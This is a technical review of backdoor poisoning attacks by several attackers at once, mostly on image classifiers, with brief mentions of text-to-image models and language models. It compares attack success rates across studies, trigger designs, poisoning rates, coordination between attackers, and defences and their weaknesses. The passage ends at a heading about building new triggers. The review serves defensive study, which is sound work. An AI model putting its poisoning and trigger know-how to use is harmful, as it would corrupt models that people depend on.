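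Datta and colleagues describe the fall in ASR as linear, but the CIFAR-10 figures are much closer to the lone attacker's ASR divided by the number of attackers, until they level off near chance, at about 10%. Adding a second attacker lowered the ASR by 47 points, and a linear fall at that rate would have reached zero with the third.

Because the attackers split a fixed part of the pool, each poisoned less data as their number grew. That reduction cannot explain the first drop, because two attackers each altered 6% of the pool, 40 times the rate that Turner and colleagues found very effective for one attacker with a corner patch. With 100 attackers, at 0.12% each, a shortage of poisoned images may well have contributed.

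The attack also became easier to notice. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18 points lower with 100 attackers than with one, although the total poisoning rate stayed at 12%.

Datta and colleagues explain backfiring as dilution. A trigger works when it is a prominent feature of the images labelled with the target class, and every additional attacker adds competing features. If this dilution happens within a class, attackers who choose the same target should harm each other most, but the researchers found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, four attackers who all wanted "bird" had a mean attack success rate of 48.5%, compared with 19.7% for four who each wanted a different label.

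The 48.5% also conflicts with another result in the same paper. In a separate series of runs with the same dataset and poisoning setting, four attackers who all chose "bird" as their target label had ASRs between 11.6% and 14.1%. The paper's description of the experiments doesn't explain the gap. Both results are far below what each attacker achieved alone, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

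### Poisoning more to beat the others

An attacker who expects competition might poison more heavily. Datta and colleagues tested this with five attackers on CIFAR-10. At the standard poisoning setting of 0.2, the attackers' ASRs ranged from 3.3% to 18.3%. When one attacker doubled its setting to 0.4, its ASR rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, while the other four had ASRs between 1.3% and 9.2%. On MNIST, the attacker that doubled its setting reached an ASR of 98.3%.

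When all five attackers raised the setting to 0.9, they all failed, with attack success rates between 6.7% and 8.3% on CIFAR-10. Datta and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction, because an attacker benefits from raising the setting alone but not when everyone does. This would also be hard to hide, since at 0.9 the attackers altered 54% of the pool.

The experiment cannot show whether the aggressive attacker won by poisoning more images or by using a larger trigger, because the setting controls both.

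### Keeping each attacker's share constant

The workshop paper *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) models the attack as a one-round game. Each attacker picks a target label, the share of pixels that the trigger replaces and the share of their own images to poison, without knowing what the others pick. The defender then picks a network, and possibly a defence, and trains on the pooled data without knowing which images are poisoned. Each attacker's payoff is their own attack success rate (ASR), and the defender's payoff is one minus the mean ASR.

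They also kept the poisoning rate per attacker constant as the number of attackers grew, so a shortage of poisoned images can't explain the results. The mean ASR still fell sharply on all four datasets they tested. When the number of attackers rose from one to 100, with each choosing a target at random, it fell from 100% to 27.5% on MNIST, from 98.1% to 12.3% on a collection of house numbers, from 89.8% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 100% to 12.6% on STL-10, another collection of object photographs.

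Unlike in the 2021 study, validation accuracy barely changed on three of the four datasets. On MNIST it was 99.7% with one attacker and with 100. This is hard to reconcile with the listed poisoning rate. Each attacker altered 0.44% of the pool, so 100 attackers altered 44%, and Datta and Shadbolt say the validation images included poisoned ones with the attackers' labels. If 44% of the validation images were poisoned and the network gave only 27.5% of those the attacker's label, validation accuracy could not have exceeded about 68%. Either the validation images were cleaner than described or the total poisoning rate was much lower than listed.

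Attackers weakened each other even on larger networks. Datta and Shadbolt tested ten networks, ranging from 15,722 to 129 million parameters. With five attackers, the mean attack success rate was already below 40% on networks of every size.

*Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a follow-up by the same two researchers, measured the ASR for 25 combinations of trigger size and poisoning rate. A lone attacker's ASR ranged from 11.5% to 100%, depending mostly on trigger size. The mean ASR ranged from 8.1% to 30.0% with ten attackers and from 8.0% to 15.2% with 100.

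Some attackers can succeed completely even when these averages are low. In four of the five runs in which ten attackers used triggers that replaced every pixel, the mean ASR was 10% with a standard deviation of 31.6 points. Ten ASRs can have that mean and standard deviation only if one is 100% and the other nine are 0%. With 100 attackers, the same calculation gives eight or more complete successes in every run with the largest triggers. The network had probably learned to give one label to every image of pure noise, so the attackers targeting that label succeeded.

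A few attackers also did well when part of the image remained visible. Datta and Shadbolt tested five attackers with different targets and triggers that covered 95% of the image. Their ASRs were 75.9%, 61.7%, 18.6%, 0.2% and 0.0%. The attacks therefore backfire on average, but some attackers may still succeed.

### Why triggered images might receive random labels

Datta and Shadbolt also offer a theorem. It states that as the number of attackers $N$ grows without limit, a network becomes equally likely to give a triggered image any label:

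$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T_i(x)) = y\big] \;\to\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

Here $T_i$ adds the trigger of attacker $i$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. With ten labels, every attacker's ASR would approach 10%.

The proof sketch treats a triggered image as the sum of a clean image and a perturbation, and splits the loss into one part for each. It then treats the perturbations from infinitely many attackers as random draws. Random perturbations produce random gradients, which determine how training adjusts the parameters. As a result, the network's response to a trigger and the label it outputs are also random.

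Several of these steps need strong assumptions. One supporting lemma uses a linear model, whose output is its parameters multiplied by the input. The loss of a real network also does not split neatly into a clean part and a trigger part. The most doubtful step is treating all the triggers together as one random quantity. An attacker may choose a pattern at random, but uses the same pattern every time and always pairs it with the same label. A network that can tell the patterns apart and has enough capacity could learn every pairing.

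According to a second theorem, backdoors weaken each other because a network has limited capacity. Training keeps a backdoor only if doing so lowers the total loss, and a network of fixed size has room for a limited number of them. But larger networks did not hold more backdoors in the experiments, as they should have if capacity were the main obstacle. Datta and Shadbolt also cite earlier work in which one backdoor occupied 0.05% of a network's capacity, so 100 backdoors of that size would occupy only 5%.

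The analysis also includes an estimate that an attacker relying on quantity alone needs more than twice as much poisoned data as everyone else supplies to force a backdoor into a network. The estimate assumes that learning the backdoor raises the loss on clean images as much as it lowers the loss on poisoned ones. In ordinary attacks, however, learning the backdoor barely raises the loss on clean images.

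Another experiment points to a different explanation. Datta and Shadbolt compared the parameters of small networks trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers. The last three networks resembled one another but differed from the network with one attacker. The researchers conclude that the networks had not stored a separate backdoor for each attacker. The networks may instead have learned a single response to random coloured pixels in general.

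### When everyone wants the same label

In cross-activation, a network would react to random pixels without distinguishing which attacker they came from. Attackers with different targets would then weaken each other's attacks, while attackers with the same target would help each other. Datta and Shadbolt's experiments on coordination fit this account well, at least for large groups of attackers.

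The experiments gave each of 100 attackers a random trigger covering about 55% of a CIFAR-10 image and varied how many attackers chose the same target. The third column of the table shows the mean ASR we would expect if the network recognised that an image contains some trigger and then output each target label in proportion to the number of attackers who chose it. If a share $q_j$ of the attackers wants label $j$, they succeed with probability $q_j$, so the predicted mean ASR is $\sum_j q_j^2$.

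| Targets of the 100 attackers | Mean ASR with random triggers | Predicted mean | Mean ASR with "orthogonal" triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels, 20 attackers each | 20.4% | 20% | 10.0% |
| "Deer" for 40, three other labels for 20 each | 30.8% | 28% | 10.0% |
| "Deer" for all | 99.8% | 100% | 23.8% |

When attackers choose among all ten labels at random, the same formula gives about 10%. This matches the value in the theorem, but for a different reason, which is that the network responds to the triggers and usually outputs a label that another attacker chose.

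The prediction is less accurate for small groups. Five attackers with triggers of the same size and five different targets had a mean ASR of 6.6%, while the formula gives 20%. When all five chose "deer" as their target, their ASRs rose to between 89.3% and 97.6%. Sharing a target did not help when only two of the five did so. Those two had ASRs of 16.4% and 8.3%, while an attacker with a target of their own reached 62.2%.

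Trigger size also mattered. Two random patterns that each cover 55% of an image overlap on about 30% of the image, which is more than half of each pattern. Triggers that covered 15% overlapped much less, and five attackers who used them with a common target had a mean ASR of 38.2%. Datta and Shadbolt suggest that overlapping triggers act as a partly shared trigger. However, the colours in the overlapping areas differed between attackers, so the network may instead have reacted to many random pixels.

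These results contradict those of the 2021 study, in which five attackers with the same target label, "bird", had ASRs below 9% when they used large triggers and poisoned 90% of their images. In the 2022 study, five attackers who all targeted "deer" and used triggers covering 95% of the image had ASRs between 91.8% and 100%. Datta and Shadbolt do not discuss the conflict. The 2022 result is easier to explain, because training a network on thousands of noisy images with the same label should make it give other noisy images that label.

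The amount of poison also complicates the comparison between 5 and 100 attackers. The paper lists a poisoning rate of 0.005 per attacker for both groups, but defines the rate as

$$\rho = (1 - V_d)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\cdot p$$

where $V_d$ is the defender's share of the pool and $p$ is the share of their own images that attackers poison. With the stated values of 0.1 and 0.55, this gives 0.005 for 100 attackers but 0.099 for five. An appendix resolves the difference. To keep the rate per attacker constant, Datta and Shadbolt set $N$ to the largest number of attackers planned for an experiment, even in runs with fewer. (The appendix also lists a defender's share of 0.5 for this experiment, which would lower the rate to about 0.003.)

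At 0.5% per attacker, the total poisoning rate was 2.5% with five attackers and 50% with 100. The ASR of 99.8% with 100 attackers therefore came from a training set in which about half of the images contained random pixels and were labeled "deer". Anyone who counted the labels would notice such an attack. The result with five attackers is more worrying because they reached nearly the same ASR with a twentieth as many poisoned images.

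Datta and Shadbolt also tested whether attackers could avoid interference by making their triggers as different as possible. They moved the triggers far apart using orthogonal matrices, which are grids of numbers whose rows are perpendicular to each other when treated as vectors. The ASR fell in almost every case, and 100 attackers averaged only 23.8% even when they shared a target. These figures include images that already belonged to the target class, so a trigger that does nothing would score about 10%.

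Li and colleagues found that different triggers can largely coexist at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Datta and Shadbolt's results with orthogonal triggers do not show that different triggers cannot coexist, because those triggers were much fainter than the random ones. The matrix entries in their formula determine how strongly the trigger replaces each pixel. In a 32 by 32 matrix, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, entries have a typical size of about 0.18, whereas the random triggers replaced pixels completely. The network still gave about 58% of the images their true label, compared with about 12% for random triggers, so it was largely ignoring the faint patterns. Datta and Shadbolt checked that random triggers worked for a lone attacker, but report no such check for orthogonal ones.

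### Adding attackers as a defence

If attackers weaken each other, a defender might benefit from having more of them. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, by Datta and colleagues, applies this idea in a defence called agent augmentation, in which the developer simulates attackers and gives each a random trigger. The developer sets aside 60% of their own images for the simulated attackers and adds triggers to some of these images, but keeps their true labels.

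On CIFAR-10, agent augmentation reduced a lone attacker's ASR from 92.5% to 7.4%. With 2 to 100 real attackers, the mean ASR was between 3.1% and 7.7%. With CutMix, a standard technique that pastes pieces of training images onto other training images, a lone attacker still had an ASR of 45.8%. Agent augmentation also lowered clean accuracy, from 92.6% to 78.9% with one attacker. With 100 attackers, who had already lowered clean accuracy to 74.5%, it fell only to 71.0%.

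It is doubtful that this defence exploits backfiring, because its simulated attackers label triggered images correctly, whereas real attackers label them wrongly. Training on correctly labelled images directly weakens the link between a trigger and its target label, as long as the network responds similarly to simulated and real triggers. The defence may therefore work by teaching the network to ignore random pixels.

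The follow-up's results help distinguish the two explanations. If augmentation only intensified backfiring, triggered images would still receive random labels, and the network would get about 10% of them right. Datta and Shadbolt expected little improvement in this number. However, the share of triggered images that received their true label rose from 12.5% to 24.5% with 2 attackers, from 13.5% to 36.5% with 5, and from 11.5% to 34.9% with 10. The mean ASR fell to 10% or less in all three cases. The network had learned, at least in part, to ignore the triggers. A more direct test would give the simulated triggers wrong labels, as real attackers do, but neither paper includes one.

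If the defence depends on the simulated triggers resembling the real ones, random pixels are an easy test, and the defence might not weaken backdoors triggered by a warped image or a pair of sunglasses. Correctly labelled examples can even make a backdoor respond more specifically to its trigger, as they did in *WaNet*.

A similar defence also removed most of the benefit attackers got from sharing a target. In Datta and Shadbolt's experiment, the defender added 20 simulated triggers to half of its own images and kept the true labels. When five attackers all targeted "deer", the defence cut their mean ASR from 93.7% to 27.4%. It slightly helped five attackers whose different targets had made them obstruct each other, raising their mean ASR from 6.6% to 15.4%.

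Datta and Shadbolt conclude that attackers facing a defence do better on average if they do not share a target. But that average includes the orthogonal triggers, which hardly worked for anyone. With random triggers, sharing a target gave 27.4%, compared with 15.4% for different targets. Datta and Shadbolt acknowledge that 27.4% is the best result for attackers who can coordinate both triggers and targets. The defence reduced the benefit of sharing a target from 87 points to 12.

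### Leaving out one contributor's data

In agent indexing, the second defence in the 2021 study, the developer trains a separate model for each contributor, using only the other contributors' data. When a contributor later submits an image, the developer uses their identity to classify it with the model trained without their data. The model that classifies an attacker's images therefore does not contain that attacker's own backdoor.

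On CIFAR-10, agent indexing reduced the ASR to between 2.1% and 7.4% and lowered clean accuracy less than agent augmentation did. Clean accuracy was 87.6% with one attacker and 82.1% with 100, which is higher than the 74.5% without any defence. The improvement is puzzling, because leaving out one of 100 attackers removes only 0.6% of the pool and leaves the other 99 attackers' poison in place.

The method requires a developer with 100 contributors to train 100 models and to know who submits each image. Datta and colleagues suggest estimating who submitted an image from its similarity to each contributor's data, but they tested only the case in which the developer already knows. They also point out that the defence fails if two attackers agree on a trigger and a target, since removing one contribution leaves the other. An attacker who registers under two names could defeat it in the same way.

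A defence that succeeds by these measures may still leave triggered images misclassified. If the network gives a stop sign a random label, an attacker who wanted it read as a speed limit fails, but one who only wanted it misread succeeds. The follow-up therefore aims to restore the true labels of triggered images as well as lower the ASR.

Its method, called agent subspace, builds on agent indexing. For each contributor, the defender trains a set of parameters on everyone else's data. All the sets start from the same point, and training includes a penalty on differences between them. The defender can then use the average of these sets as a single model, or combine the predictions of many models sampled from the region between them. The defender no longer needs to know who submits an image, but must still know who supplied the training data.

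With this defence, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 48.5%, 55.0% and 62.9% of triggered images when there were 2, 5 and 10 attackers. With agent indexing, the figures were 32.0%, 49.5% and 55.8%. The mean attack success rate with agent subspace was 5.1%, 3.4% and 10.1%. Datta and Shadbolt do not report accuracy on ordinary images under each defence, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. An attacker with two accounts would remain a problem here too, because each set of parameters leaves out only one contributor.

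## Experiments in which several backdoors coexist

In later experiments, most of the attacks succeeded instead of backfiring. Networks trained on the same dataset as in the first Oxford study, with about as much poison per attacker, learned ten backdoors at once, most of them with an attack success rate (ASR) above 85%. The results most likely differ because of the triggers. The Oxford attackers all used random pixels, which may be hard for a network to tell apart, whereas the later experiments mostly combined triggers of different kinds.

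### Ten kinds of trigger in one dataset

Li and colleagues took ten triggers from earlier attacks. Three cover a small part of the picture: a single pixel (OnePixel), the BadNets checkerboard, and Trojan, a patch that the attacker optimises. Adv is an adversarially altered version of the checkerboard. Blend, SIG, Nash, Smooth and WaNet alter the whole picture. Blend adds a faint pattern, SIG adds faint wave-shaped stripes, Nash applies a photo filter, and WaNet warps the picture. Dynamic generates a new pattern for each picture.

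In the main experiment, Li and colleagues put each trigger in a separate part of CIFAR-10's training set, as if ten attackers had worked independently. They call this parallel poisoning. They used two conventional image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, and two vision transformers, which cut a picture into squares and process the squares as a sequence. In one version, all triggers had the same target label. In another, every trigger moved a picture to the next class in the list, so the network still had to recognise the picture. In a third, the targets were random. The table shows the mean ASR over all triggers and networks.

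| Poisoning rate per trigger (total) | Altered pictures per trigger | One common target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10%) | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 0.1% (1%) | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.05% (0.5%) | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.02% (0.2%) | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

In the random version, each trigger must have had one random target that stayed fixed, although according to the paper a new label is drawn for each altered picture. If that were so, no network could predict the label a test picture should receive, and the ASR would stay near 10%, but several triggers scored above 99%. Ten random draws from ten labels give six or seven different labels on average, so some triggers probably shared a target.

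At 500 pictures per trigger, the backdoors coexisted. With random targets, the mean attack success rate was between 85.9% and 86.7% on all four networks, and clean accuracy averaged 95.3%. The 98.5% success rate for triggers with a common target is weaker evidence of coexistence, because those triggers may share a backdoor.

The mean of 86.4% also combines two very different results. Eight of the triggers averaged 96.3%, but the BadNets checkerboard reached only 51.6% and Adv, its altered version, 41.8%. With a common target, these two triggers had ASRs of almost 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns like these. A more specific explanation is that the networks often confused the two. If a network cannot tell two triggers apart, it can give a picture with either trigger only one of the two target labels, so the two ASRs should add up to about 100%.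 On the four networks, the sums were between 90.7% and 95.8%.

A second experiment, without the Adv trigger, supports this explanation. Li and colleagues poisoned 20 classes from ImageNet with five triggers, at a total rate of 10%. The checkerboard had a mean ASR of 91.5% with random targets, close to its 94.1% with a common target. Blend, SIG and Nash also exceeded 80% in both versions. Trojan reached only about a third even with a common target, so conflicting targets cannot explain its low ASR.

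The ASR fell steeply when each trigger had only a few pictures, though much more for some triggers than for others. With ten pictures each and a common target, Dynamic still had an ASR of 90.3%, while Smooth had 1.8%. With random targets, Blend, SIG and Dynamic kept ASRs of about 50%, and Nash dropped below 1%. These falls do not show that the triggers interfered with each other, because Li and colleagues did not test single triggers at such low rates, and a lone attacker with ten pictures might do just as badly. They attribute the falls mainly to differences in the triggers' strength. The next-class version probably fell fastest because the attacker's ten pictures had to teach the network a separate change for each of the ten classes.

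Li and colleagues compared triggers alone and together at a total poisoning rate of 10%. On ResNet-18, the attack success rate averaged 97.96% for single triggers and 97.95% for ten triggers together. Sharing the model therefore did not measurably reduce the attackers' success, even though each of the ten triggers had only a tenth as many poisoned pictures as a lone trigger. However, all ten triggers had the same target label, so the comparison provides little evidence about attackers who want different labels.

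### Overwriting and cross-activation

Attackers may also poison a model one after another. For example, someone may download a model that already contains a backdoor and train it further on data that a second attacker has poisoned. To imitate this, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in stages, with one trigger per stage and ten epochs (passes through the training data) in each. The OnePixel trigger's ASR fell from 91.85% after its own stage to 40.95% after the BadNets stage and 2.48% after the Trojan stage. Later stages weakened almost every trigger in the same way.

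This overwriting is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the training data. According to its formula, the earlier attackers' pictures stay in the dataset when a new attacker adds more. The final dataset would therefore contain all the triggers, as it does in parallel poisoning, where OnePixel had an ASR of 94.5% on the same network with a common target. The overwriting would be easier to explain if each stage included only the newest attacker's pictures. In that case, it would threaten attackers whose poison is absent from later training, but not those whose poison stays in a shared dataset.

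Li and colleagues also report cross-activation in the same experiment, where the Trojan trigger activated Dynamic's backdoor with an ASR of 93.66% and the Dynamic trigger activated Trojan's with an ASR of 79.18%. They suggest that the two patterns resemble each other because optimisation produced both.

A high attack success rate (ASR) demonstrates cross-activation only if the trigger works before the network is trained on it. A high ASR after that may only mean that the trigger's own backdoor survived. According to the caption of the paper's results matrix, each row is a training stage and each column is a tested trigger. On that reading, the BadNets row shows that Trojan, Blend and Dynamic all had ASRs of 100% when the network had learned only OnePixel and BadNets. Adv, Smooth and Nash had ASRs between 38% and 56% at that stage.

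However, the paper's text also treats that row as the history of the BadNets trigger itself, and says that the Dynamic stage revived it from 45% to 100%. Under that reading, the row shows how well BadNets survived and gives no evidence about whether other triggers worked early. The figures for Trojan and Dynamic are less ambiguous. Trojan's stage came before Dynamic's, so the Dynamic trigger worked on either 79.18% or 93.66% of pictures, depending on the reading, before the network had trained on it.

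A trigger can succeed early only if the existing backdoor produces the label that the trigger's owner wants, so these triggers must have shared a target. An attacker with a different target would cause a misclassification but not get the label they wanted. The matrix also covers only poisoned networks. Tests on a clean network would show whether some of these patterns push pictures toward the target label without any backdoor.

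Li and colleagues also combined several triggers in the same picture, as colluding attackers might. They blended in BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet one at a time:

$$x_k = \lambda\,\tau_k + (1-\lambda)\,x_{k-1}, \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture and $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th trigger. After four steps, the last trigger has a weight of 25% in the result, the first about 10.5% and the original picture about 32%, so the order determines how visible each trigger is.

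The combined trigger had an ASR of at least 90%, but its parts worked less well separately. Nash alone reached 96.7% within the first 20 epochs and then fell to 52.9%, while WaNet fell from 45.8% to 21.4%. Halfway through training, Blend and SIG also activated the backdoor even though neither was part of the combination, but they no longer did by the end. Colluding attackers can therefore share such a backdoor if each uses the full combination, but an attacker who uses only one part will succeed less often. The paper describes Dynamic inconsistently, both as a poor component and as one that keeps a high ASR in every order.

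### The same attacks alone and in company

Alex and colleagues tested interference more directly. Each attack used the same amount of poisoned data whether it was used alone or with others, and each had a different target. They trained ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, for 100 epochs. No image contained more than one trigger.

Two of the triggers were in a corner of the picture: a four-pixel checkerboard and a single pixel. Two others were faint patterns blended into the whole picture, one of random noise and one of dimples. The frequency attack changed the picture's frequency components, which describe how finely its brightness varies. The stripes attack was the only one that kept correct labels. Narcissus, whose trigger the attacker optimises, altered only 25 pictures and was used only on CIFAR-10.

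| Attack | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | German signs, alone | German signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Dimples | 99.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Stripes | 18.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 49.4% |
| Narcissus | 75.6% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Frequency | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
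| Mean | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |

On average, the attacks did slightly better together than alone. Clean accuracy was 91.8% with all seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% with all six on German traffic signs (GTSRB), both within about half a point of the single-attack averages.

The poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 are not entirely clear. The paper lists 1% for every attack except Narcissus, for a total of about 6%, but elsewhere it gives a total of about 8% and a maximum of 3% for a single attack. Both statements would be true if one attack used 3% and five others used 1% each. Even so, most attackers altered no more data than each of the ten attackers in the first Oxford study.

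The strangest result came from the single-pixel trigger on traffic signs. It failed completely on its own, although the attacker had altered 4% of the data, but its ASR reached 93.1% alongside other attacks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap also appeared when Alex and colleagues retrained the network on data filtered by various defences. After five of the filters, the ASR was between 0.5% and 2.4% when the single pixel was the only attack, and between 91% and 94% when other attacks were present.

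Alex and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard helped the single pixel because it occupied the same corner and trained the network to attend to that area. The two attacks had different targets, so the single pixel could not have used the checkerboard's backdoor. An experiment with only these two triggers could test this explanation, but they did not run one. The explanation also does not account for CIFAR-10, where the single pixel's ASR fell by half when the model contained other backdoors.

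That fall is less certain, however. In networks retrained after three of the filters, the single pixel's ASR ranged from 50% to 58% alone and from 42% to 71% alongside other backdoors, so variation between training runs could hide a moderate effect. The stripes' ASR alone was 18.9% without any filter but about 40% after some of the filters, which removes most of the apparent gain from adding other backdoors. The filters also changed the training data, so these runs are only a rough guide to chance variation.

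### From ten targets to thousands

One network can hold far more than ten backdoors. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) gave each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, its own trigger, so that a single attacker could choose any class after training. Their comparison experiment is closer to the case of independent attackers, because it used 1,000 unrelated random triggers. Each trigger was a grid of 30 randomly coloured squares covering the same 3.8% of the picture.

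On ResNet-18, these random triggers had a mean ASR of 2.1% with 5,000 altered pictures (five per class) and 100% with 8,000 (eight per class). The network learned the triggers only after about 70 epochs, when it had begun to memorise its training pictures, so they hardly worked if the developer stopped training earlier. A thousand backdoors, each with a different target, can therefore coexist in the type of network that Datta and colleagues used, at least when the triggers are easy to tell apart.

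Schneider and colleagues' attack needs fewer pictures because its triggers are related. They reduced an existing classifier's features to the 30 that best separate the classes, then gave each class a code of 30 ones and zeros. A one means the class's average for that feature is above the average over all classes. Each class's trigger shows its code as black and white squares, so similar classes have similar triggers, and learning one trigger helps the network learn others.

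With two altered pictures per class, or 0.16% of the training set in total, the coded triggers had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 80.1%. Their median ASR across classes was 98%, but at least one class had an ASR of zero. The random triggers had a mean ASR of 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With eight pictures per class, the coded triggers reached 95.7%, slightly below the random ones, because 30 digits were too few to give every class a different code.

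To measure how poisoning some classes affected attacks on others, Schneider and colleagues poisoned one image in each of 100 classes, then added increasing amounts of poison for the other 900. The attack success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost zero to more than 70%. It still reached 67.7% when the additional poison was spread over only 100 other classes. Random triggers did not produce this increase. Poison for one class can thus reduce the poison needed to attack another, but only if the attackers use the same code, which non-colluding attackers would not do.

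With the same number of altered pictures, related triggers could also cover more classes than random ones. Schneider and colleagues altered 12,000 pictures in larger subsets of ImageNet. With 2,000 classes, both kinds of trigger had attack success rates above 99%. With 4,000 classes, the related triggers reached 91.8% and the random ones 0.03%. With 6,000 classes, the related triggers fell to 47.3%, while the random ones stayed near zero.

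The patches in these pictures are visible. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network that models the relations between classes to generate a nearly invisible pattern for each class. It reports attack success rates of up to 91.3% on ImageNet-1K and poisoning rates as low as 0.16%.

Backdoors also coexist in models that generate pictures from text. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, implanted up to ten backdoors in Stable Diffusion, each with its own text trigger. Such a model has one part that turns text into numbers and another that turns those numbers into a picture, and the attack needs a backdoor in both. When the text contains a trigger, the first part produces an unusual list of numbers, which causes the second to produce either a fixed picture or one in the style of Van Gogh.

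In one test all the backdoors produced the fixed picture, in another they all produced the style, and in a third the researchers alternated between the two. Even with ten backdoors, both the attack and the model's ordinary output were only slightly worse. However, Jiang and colleagues controlled the training and wrote separate loss terms for the attack and for normal behaviour. Ten triggers with at most two kinds of output are also an easier test than ten attackers with ten different goals.

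### Why backfiring and coexistence can both occur

In the first Oxford study, by Datta and colleagues, ten attackers each poisoned 1.2% of the pool and had a mean ASR of 12.7%. In Li and colleagues' experiment with random targets, ten triggers averaged more than 86% with a poisoning rate of only 1% each. Dilution alone cannot explain this gap, and the network cannot explain it either, because both results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table uses Li and colleagues' results for that network.

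| Experiment | Triggers | Poisoning rate per trigger | Epochs | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | 10 patterns of random pixels | 1.2% | 50 | 12.7% |
| Li and colleagues, random targets | 10 of different kinds | 1% | 60 | 85.9% |
| Alex and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 of different kinds | mostly 1% | 100 | 81.1% |
| Schneider and colleagues, random triggers | 1,000 grids of coloured squares | 0.0006% | up to 90 | 100% |

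The similarity of the triggers explains most of the pattern. Suppose that a network reacts to $N$ triggers in exactly the same way, and that each has a different target. Every triggered picture receives only one label, so the $N$ ASRs can add up to at most 100%, and

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ASR}_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}$$

The limit is 50% for two attackers, 20% for five and 10% for ten. Datta and colleagues measured 45.4%, 22.3% and 12.7%, respectively. Li and colleagues' two confusable triggers, the checkerboard and Adv, averaged 46.7% with random targets, close to the 45.4% that Datta and colleagues measured for two attackers. The other eight triggers in the same networks were barely affected.

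Clean accuracy fits this explanation too. In the first Oxford study it fell from 92.6% with one attacker to 79.2% with ten, although the total amount of poison was the same. A network that can recognise a trigger can learn the attacker's label for it without changing how it classifies clean pictures. If it cannot tell the triggers apart, their conflicting labels act like ordinary labelling errors, which harm recognition in general. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92.0% with ten triggers and random targets.

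Schneider and colleagues' 1,000 coloured grids show that networks can sometimes tell random triggers apart. But those grids were made of squares of eight by eight pixels in a fixed place, whereas the Oxford triggers were single pixels scattered over a small picture. A network may detect scattered coloured pixels without learning which pattern they form. When Schneider and colleagues instead blended random grids faintly over the whole picture, the ASR stayed at 0.1% even with 8,000 altered pictures. A lone attacker with eight such pictures might also have failed, so this result does not show whether the triggers interfered with each other or were too weak to begin with.

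Datta and Shadbolt varied the trigger size with five attackers who had different targets. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 14.6% when the triggers covered 15% of the picture, 6.6% at 55% and 31.3% at 95%, so smaller triggers did not let the backdoors coexist. At the smallest size, the first attacker's pattern shared only about 13% to 21% of its positions with each of the others, so overlap cannot fully explain the confusion. The result at 15% is harder to interpret because small triggers sometimes fail even when there is only one attacker.

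The effect of sharing a target label depends on how distinct the triggers are. A shared target raised Li and colleagues' mean ASR from 86.4% to 98.5%, with most of the gain coming from the two confusable triggers. For Datta and Shadbolt's five attackers with medium-sized triggers, a shared target raised the mean from 6.6% to 93.7%. Confusable triggers would produce this pattern, but the 2021 study does not fit the pattern, because its attackers often failed even when they all chose "bird" as their target.

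Differences in training are a less likely cause. Schneider and colleagues' random triggers needed about 70 epochs, 20 more than Datta and colleagues used, but each trigger had only eight altered pictures. The network therefore processed each trigger about 560 times before the trigger began to work. Each of the ten attackers in Datta and colleagues' experiment had roughly 600 pictures, so the network processed each attacker's pictures a total of about 30,000 times in 50 epochs. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 for only 60 epochs and fine-tuned their vision transformers for just 5 to 10. Batch sizes, step sizes and the random cropping of pictures also differed, and any of these could affect how well a network recognises scattered pixels.

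Small test sets add noise, but far too little to explain the gap. With five attackers at the standard setting, every ASR that Datta and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests they tested about 60 triggered pictures per attacker. Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 with random targets suggest about 90 pictures per trigger. With 60 pictures, an ASR of 13% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Alex and colleagues used the whole test set except the target class, or 9,000 pictures on CIFAR-10, and still found coexistence.

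Researchers have tested several of these factors directly. Datta and Shadbolt varied the size of the triggers and the number of attackers, without reducing each attacker's poison. They also varied the targets and the network, as did Li and colleagues. Alex and colleagues compared attacks alone and alongside others at equal strength. But neither Datta and Shadbolt nor Li and colleagues tested the other group's triggers in their own set-up. If ten patterns of random pixels failed under Li and colleagues' training procedure, and Li and colleagues' ten kinds of trigger succeeded under Datta and Shadbolt's, the triggers would be the cause. If the results depended on the training procedure instead, the explanation that some triggers are easily confused would be wrong.

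## Experiments on who else can use a backdoor

Many backdoors respond to more patterns than the one the attacker trained into the model. One attacker's trigger can activate another's backdoor (cross-activation), and outsiders who have poisoned nothing can use backdoors too. With only a poisoned image classifier and some test images, researchers built patches that worked better than the original trigger. Backdoors in language models vary more. Some respond to a single fragment of the trigger phrase, while others respond to little except the full phrase. Outsiders get only the output that the original attacker chose, so a backdoor is useful to them only if they want that output.

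### Building a new trigger from the model

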